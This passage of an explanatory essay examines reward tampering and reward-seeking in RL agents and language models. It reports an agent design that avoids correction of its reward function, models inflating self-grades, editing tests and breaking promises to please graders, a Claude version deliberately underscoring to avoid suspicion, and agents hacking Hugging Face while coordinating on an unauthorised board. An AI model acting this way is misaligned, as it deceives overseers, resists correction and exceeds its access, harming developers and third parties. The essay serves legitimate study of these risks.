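Cohen's agent gives false information to the program that calculates its reward, without changing the program itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this from changing the program. An agent tampers with its *reward function* if it inappropriately changes the rule that turns information into reward, for instance by rewriting the code or manipulating the people who update it. It tampers with the function's *input* if it makes the information misleading. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver, use the bug to appear to be at its destination, and stop driving.

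They illustrate the first kind of tampering with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but its reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The table gives the reward per step for a grid with two rocks and one diamond, once everything is in place.

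| Plan | Scored by the function in force at that time | Scored by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Make both values +1 and bring in everything | 3 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user and bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 |

A standard RL agent uses the first column of scores, so it tampers. Everitt and colleagues credit the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the idea of using the second column instead. The standard agent maximises the sum of Fₜ(sₜ), where Fₜ is the reward function at time t and sₜ is the situation at that time. The alternative agent maximises the sum of F_now(sₜ), where F_now is its current reward function. It gains nothing by making diamonds count as +1 later, because its current function gives them −1.

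However, this agent has a reason to avoid the user. It foresees that after a correction it would start collecting diamonds, which is bad according to its present function. It therefore keeps the mistaken function and collects rocks. Its designers have prevented one type of tampering but made their own mistakes hard to fix.

Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as though it will always act on its present function. It ignores how corrections would affect its later choices, so passing the user seems to make no difference. When it passes the user on its way to the rocks, the user corrects the function, and it collects diamonds from then on. Because it doesn't plan for changes to its function, it doesn't protect the function against accidents or sabotage, and it may spend hours pushing rocks into the goal area only to push them out again after a correction.

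Both versions depend on the reward function affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, the agent might change that function to convince them that it was willing to cooperate.

Other designs treat the user's behaviour as evidence about the reward function the user wants. Such an agent visits the user as soon as possible to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds. But its designers have to specify in advance how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. It may also have such a strong incentive to gather information that it interrogates the user by force.

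In a related design, the agent works out which reward function people would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and then maximises that function. It can't gain by manipulating people, because the function depends on an imagined history in which it didn't manipulate them. But the calculation may be very demanding, and the agent may ignore a correction that people make only because of something it actually did.

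None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false input to a reward function it leaves intact. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens and look towards the goal area, and the function counts the pictures as diamonds. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world instead of what it observes. Under this proposal, an agent that tapes pictures to its lens gains no reward from them, because it knows they are pictures.

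For this to work, the agent needs accurate beliefs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent without them has simpler and more serious problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair, but the reward function also has to read the beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that there is a diamond in the goal area and stores this as the pair (0.9, 0.1), but further training reverses the order. A reward function that still reads the pair in the old order will now encourage the opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward could instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In principle, such a function could reward only the history of an agent that does the task properly, but writing it might be harder than programming the task directly.

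They conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, a combination of these designs would leave an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. However, they consider only what designers tell an agent to maximise, not whether training will produce an agent that maximises it, which is the question Turner raises. Their designs also don't help anyone write a good reward function.

### The idealised agent and Nozick's machine

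*Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) compares RL agents with hedonistic act utilitarians, who judge each act by how much pleasure it produces. But an RL agent counts only its own reward, whereas utilitarians count everyone's pleasure. Psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately seek only their own pleasure, is a closer comparison, with reward in place of pleasure.

Suppose someone offers the idealised agent Nozick's machine, modified to supply the maximum reward as well. The agent might still refuse the 1989 version, in which the user forgets that she is in a machine, because it could no longer guard its supply of reward. It would probably rather stay outside and build a machine it could defend. But it would plug in at once if it were certain that Nozick's friendly beings would keep the machine running forever, so its refusal would not show that it cared about reality. Nozick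 asks his readers to assume that the machine is reliable, and most of the students who read his 1974 version still turned it down.

Cohen's six assumptions all rest on the premise that an agent ranks its plans by how much reward it predicts, and this premise fails for people. Olds in effect carried out Cohen's test on rats in the 1950s, and anyone can read about the result, yet very few people ask for an electrode. Ignorance of where reward comes from therefore doesn't explain their refusal.

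Some of the six assumptions fail for people as well. Testing is risky for people, because trying heroin may change what a person wants, while the idealised agent can try anything and keep the same goal. One person also could not defeat everyone else to secure a lifetime of direct reward. If people did rank plans by predicted reward, these obstacles might stop them from trying to take over the world, but they would not explain why people turn down a safe and reliable experience machine.

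The design from Everitt and colleagues that most resembles people is the agent that judges the future by its present reward function and resists changes to it. A parent who would hate to stop loving her children is similarly protecting her present values. But the comparison isn't exact, because designers can write the agent's reward function as a separate piece of code, whereas a person's values change with experience.

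One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that people are also a counterexample because evolution selected them for reproductive success, yet few of them try to maximise it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example, and that it can test a policy only through the lives of real people. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test its policies in imagined situations, including ones that had never occurred, and quickly discard those that earned less reward. This would make reward-seeking more likely if the imagined situations included chances to tamper and the algorithm counted the resulting reward. Designers might be able to leave such situations out, or count tampering as a failure.

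A trained network may also differ from the idealised agent in how it judges its plans. *Reward Function Design* explains that *actor-critic* systems train one part to act and another to estimate how good situations are, and that the network generally judges complex plans by those estimates rather than by the reward function itself. Training makes the estimates match reward in familiar situations, but they may be badly wrong in new ones. A plan to seize control of the reward signal would be new, at least the first time, so the network might reject it even though it would earn enormous reward, just as the mother turns down the electrode. The network might also favour another unfamiliar plan that earns no reward and that nobody wants.

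Cohen expects such mistakes to limit what an agent can do. He discusses an agent that has always found a star on the right of the screen and then enters a level where the star is on the left. A capable agent should try one direction, see whether it gets reward, and adjust. If the agent no longer receives reward once people start using it, it can't do this, and Cohen thinks it will be less useful for some tasks. But people could tell it to go to the star, which would give it evidence about its goal without any reward.

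Cohen imagines a chat assistant that has learned to treat hearing "perfect, that's great" as success. If it judges its plans by whether it will hear those words, it has a reason to interfere with what its microphone picks up. Fake praise would be of no use to it if it instead cares about solving people's problems and treats praise only as a sign that it has done so. Both kinds of assistant would have behaved the same way throughout training if they never had a chance to fake the praise.

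## What trained AI agents do when they can seize reward

Researchers have given trained agents opportunities much like the chat assistant's chance to fake praise. In a simple case, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) let language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, grade their own work, and in some runs used those grades as the reward.

### Models that grade their own work

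Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions. In the Control condition, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the Honest condition, the model also graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the reward was still the outside score. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's grade was the reward. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same instructions, so any difference between them should come from whether the model's grade set the reward.

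When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting also measured grade inflation, which is the average grade minus the average outside score. On summaries it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so the models overrated their summaries even when they gained nothing by it, and using the grade as the reward added about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may be due to the outside score, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference summary and can therefore be low for a good summary that uses different words.

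Grade inflation was much lower on film reviews, about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to exploit its reward and still perform the task.

We would expect these results from REINFORCE. A model that honestly grades a summary worth 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2, but it can get 1 by giving itself a 1, regardless of the summary's quality. Training therefore strengthens the tendency to give high grades and does nothing to improve the summaries. As with the trash robot, this doesn't show that the model wants reward. To find out, someone could tell it that low grades now earn more reward and see whether it starts giving itself zeros without further training.

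### A need that one action can relieve

Africa and Ting's models could earn the maximum reward every time. An agent might have less to gain from a shortcut if its reward had a cap, as when food stops being rewarding to someone who is full. Metoyer (2026) tested this idea in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, using a version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory that reward is the reduction of a need.

Metoyer's agent moves around a small grid, where it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earns up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for getting there sooner. It also has three needs, which it relieves by seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, and the agent's drive is the sum of their squares, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. As in the original theory, a fall in the drive counts as reward and a rise as a loss. Because the drive can't fall below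 0, the agent can earn at most 0.75 overall from relief in one attempt at the task, however often it relieves its needs.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that resets all three needs to zero. Using it at the start earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, and the drive is 0.03. A second reset earns 0.03, which only makes up for what the agent lost as its needs grew.

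An agent with the reset could still earn more reward by reaching the goal than by abandoning the task. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75, while one that reset its needs once or twice and also reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. Even so, agents learned to solve the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second, similar task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

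At the end of training, the agents were still acting almost at random, and in two of the four settings for the first task they used the reset less often than an agent choosing at random would, so they had not become obsessed with it. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that an agent acting at random already uses the reset often enough to keep its needs low. The frequent small rewards for relief may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. When Metoyer retested the trained agents, they collected 93 to 96% of the maximum relief.

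Charging for each use of the reset solved the problem, as the results for one setting show.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that learned the task | Typical share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1, which is small compared with the reward of nearly 1 for reaching the goal. For comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded when the agent had no needs, and all 20 did when it had needs but no reset. The needs helped the agent learn as long as it could relieve them only by acting in the grid.

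Metoyer's agents neglected the task even though they had little to gain from more resets, so satiation alone doesn't keep a learner from being diverted by direct reward. This weakens one possible explanation of why people refuse direct reward, which is that those whose needs are already met have little to gain from an electrode. Satiation also can't explain why someone who is lonely or in pain would refuse. The price and risks of drugs may do more to keep people away from them.

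Metoyer makes no claim about evolved rewards. One obvious weakness in the comparison with people is that most of the agents had the reset from the beginning and never learned the task, whereas adults who turn down an electrode already have lives they value. Training an agent to reach the goal reliably before giving it the reset would make the comparison closer.

### Turner's reply about reward hacking

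Larger language models often engage in *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by an unintended solution. For instance, a model that has to write a program may instead write out the answers that the tests check for. People have asked Turner whether this refutes his claim that trained agents don't aim at reward. He replies that it doesn't, because the term covers two kinds of behaviour. An agent may try to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. Or it may exploit a gap in how its designers specified the task, without caring about the number. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is of the second kind.

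He has also described what would change his mind. Researchers would have to offer a trained system a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, which is the choice that defines a reward optimiser. The system would have to take the reward more than 70% of the time in a wide range of situations, by interfering with the reward signal or deceiving whoever assigns it. This behaviour would also have to come from ordinary RL training, rather than from instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.

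Neither experiment above offered this choice. Africa and Ting's models could have written good summaries and still graded them 1, and Metoyer's agents could have used the reset and then reached the goal.

Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic used training to nudge a version of its language model, Claude, step by step towards modifying its own reward function. The model modified it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This low rate counts against a strong general desire for reward, although the few cases show that such training can lead to tampering.

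However, Turner has withdrawn one of his earlier arguments. He had reasoned that a desire for reward would have to form early in training, before an agent knew what reward was. This seems right for people, who value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its RL training begins, so RL can strengthen thoughts about reward from early on. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still predicts that RL won't produce it spontaneously.

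### Models that reason about their graders

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can check whether they think about reward. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI did this for the company's o3 model in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They examined versions saved during RL training meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or monitoring that isn't part of the task's scenario.

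Metagaming became more common during training, in ordinary engineering tasks as well as in tests of honesty. It also increased in a task where the model's reasoning did not get longer. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. At one point it considered which answers would "maximize final reward".

Later training, which included safety training, had mixed effects. In a task where the model could falsify records, the share of answers with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Where it fell, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. Metagaming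 seems to be rare in everyday use, since the researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

Even explicit reasoning about reward is weak evidence of a model's motive. Turner points out that when a model writes that an action will bring more reward, it may just mean that the action is a good way to do the task. The model may also be imitating how people write about AI, or it may value reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical response to OpenAI's work, questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming.

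*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests a model by having the user claim to be one of its graders. A second model checks whether the tested model's reasoning mentions this claim, gives it as a reason for answering, or shows suspicion that the conversation is a test. Mentioning the grader and then ignoring it is different from answering because of the grader. But even a model that answers because of the grader may want a good grade only as a means to something else.

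### Instructions against reward

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simple test that gives a model reason to think that reward and its instructions conflict. The instructions call for one kind of number, but a hint suggests that another kind will earn reward. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training followed the hint more often than an earlier version or the released model did.

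The late version sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that this would be misaligned, or that people would review its reasoning. In one case it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff. It also followed a hint written in a programming language known for being very hard to read, so it was willing to work hard to find out what would score.

This comes closer to Turner's test, because a model that follows the hint fails to do what it was asked. But the model only has to write a different number, and doesn't interfere with the reward signal. It may also be unsure whether the instruction or the hint shows what its developers want.

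One commenter on this test argued that such blatant cheating suggests the model wanted reward on the task at hand, since a model with long-term plans would try to hide its misbehaviour. A defender of the research replied that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers wanted it to exploit the hint. He thinks nobody can yet tell whether this model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

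### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Capable models may also recognise hints in a prompt as signs of a test. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to avoid this by changing what models believed before testing them. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership wants the task finished. The documents described what each party wanted, but not how AI models behave.

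They then gave both copies a programming task in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often versions of o3 from early and late in the same capabilities training broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
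| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. The late version already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so most of the 78-point difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, o3's choices changed much less during training. This is good evidence that training increased the influence of beliefs about the grader in particular.

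They then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. Changing a belief about the grader's preferred style moved the behaviour of gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average before this training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5 the figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. Turner is right that reward hacking doesn't prove a desire for reward, but training that reinforces such hacking may make that desire more likely.

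These models don't clearly meet the definition of a reward optimiser. Højmark and colleagues use a broader idea, counting a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that breaks its promise gives up honesty but still finishes the task. The test also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval in itself or wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself.

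The evidence of an increase comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But Højmark and colleagues also cite work on another model, Claude Fable 5, in which Anthropic identified internal activity that represented the grader. Suppressing this activity changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This representation was therefore helping the model to earn reward, although this doesn't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake.

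### Cheating and break-ins in 2026

Models have also cheated in tests that were not designed to study their motives. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated often enough to change its measured *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that a model can complete half the time. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see.

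They also describe a case from Anthropic in which a version of Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up part of a score to avoid suspicion is odd for an agent that cares only about its score on the task, unless it expects a penalty for being caught.

In a more serious incident that summer, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They coordinated the attack on an unauthorised message board. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI looking into it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

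SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion on the board was about passing supposedly impossible security challenges by tricking the program that scored them. It quotes the investigators' conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's earlier account that the agents broke in to steal the solutions.

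The agents' interest in the scorer suggests that they were not simply trying to solve the security problems, since tricking a scorer doesn't solve them. But an agent might study a scorer because it values a high score, thinks its assigned task is to pass, or expects a good result to help it later. METR regards the motives behind such incidents, and how training produced them, as questions for further investigation. Researchers could help distinguish these motives by telling similar agents that nobody will use the score and seeing whether they still try to break into the scorer.

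### How people and trained agents compare

Varied training may have opposite effects on people and models. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical discussion of when reward-seeking should arise, points out that a model could in principle earn high reward by memorising a good action for every training situation. Memorising becomes harder as the situations multiply, and Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on working out what the grader will reward, because that helps in almost any task. People also learn from many kinds of reward, but they have no single grader to study, so they may come to value food, friends and work separately.

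The effect of a first exposure is also hard to compare between people and AI agents. Surveys have counted how many people become dependent after trying a drug, but the experiments on agents measured the effect of many rewarded shortcuts, not of one. In the table, "measured" means that researchers have observed the effect, not that it explains why people refuse direct reward or why agents pursue it.

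| | People | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the signal | Drugs and electrodes can act directly on the brain's reward circuits. **Measured** | Models learned to give themselves high grades when the grade was their reward. **Measured** |
| Satiation | People may want direct reward less when their needs are met. **Conjectured** | Agents neglected their task even though relief of their needs had a cap. **Measured** |
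| Social reward | Pride and imagined approval may make it easier to refuse. **Conjectured** | Agents may seek a grader's approval without taking pride in what they do unseen. **Conjectured** |
| Variety of training | Many separate sources of reward may lead people to value many separate things. **Conjectured** | Many different tasks may favour agents that work out what the grader wants. **Conjectured** |
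| Cost of tampering | Vouchers for drug-free tests, which people lose by taking cocaine, reduced its use. **Measured** | A cost of 0.1 for each reset restored the task in all 20 runs. **Measured** |
| Effect of first exposure | Most people who tried cocaine, alcohol or cannabis never became dependent. **Measured** | One rewarded shortcut may make the next one more likely. **Conjectured** |
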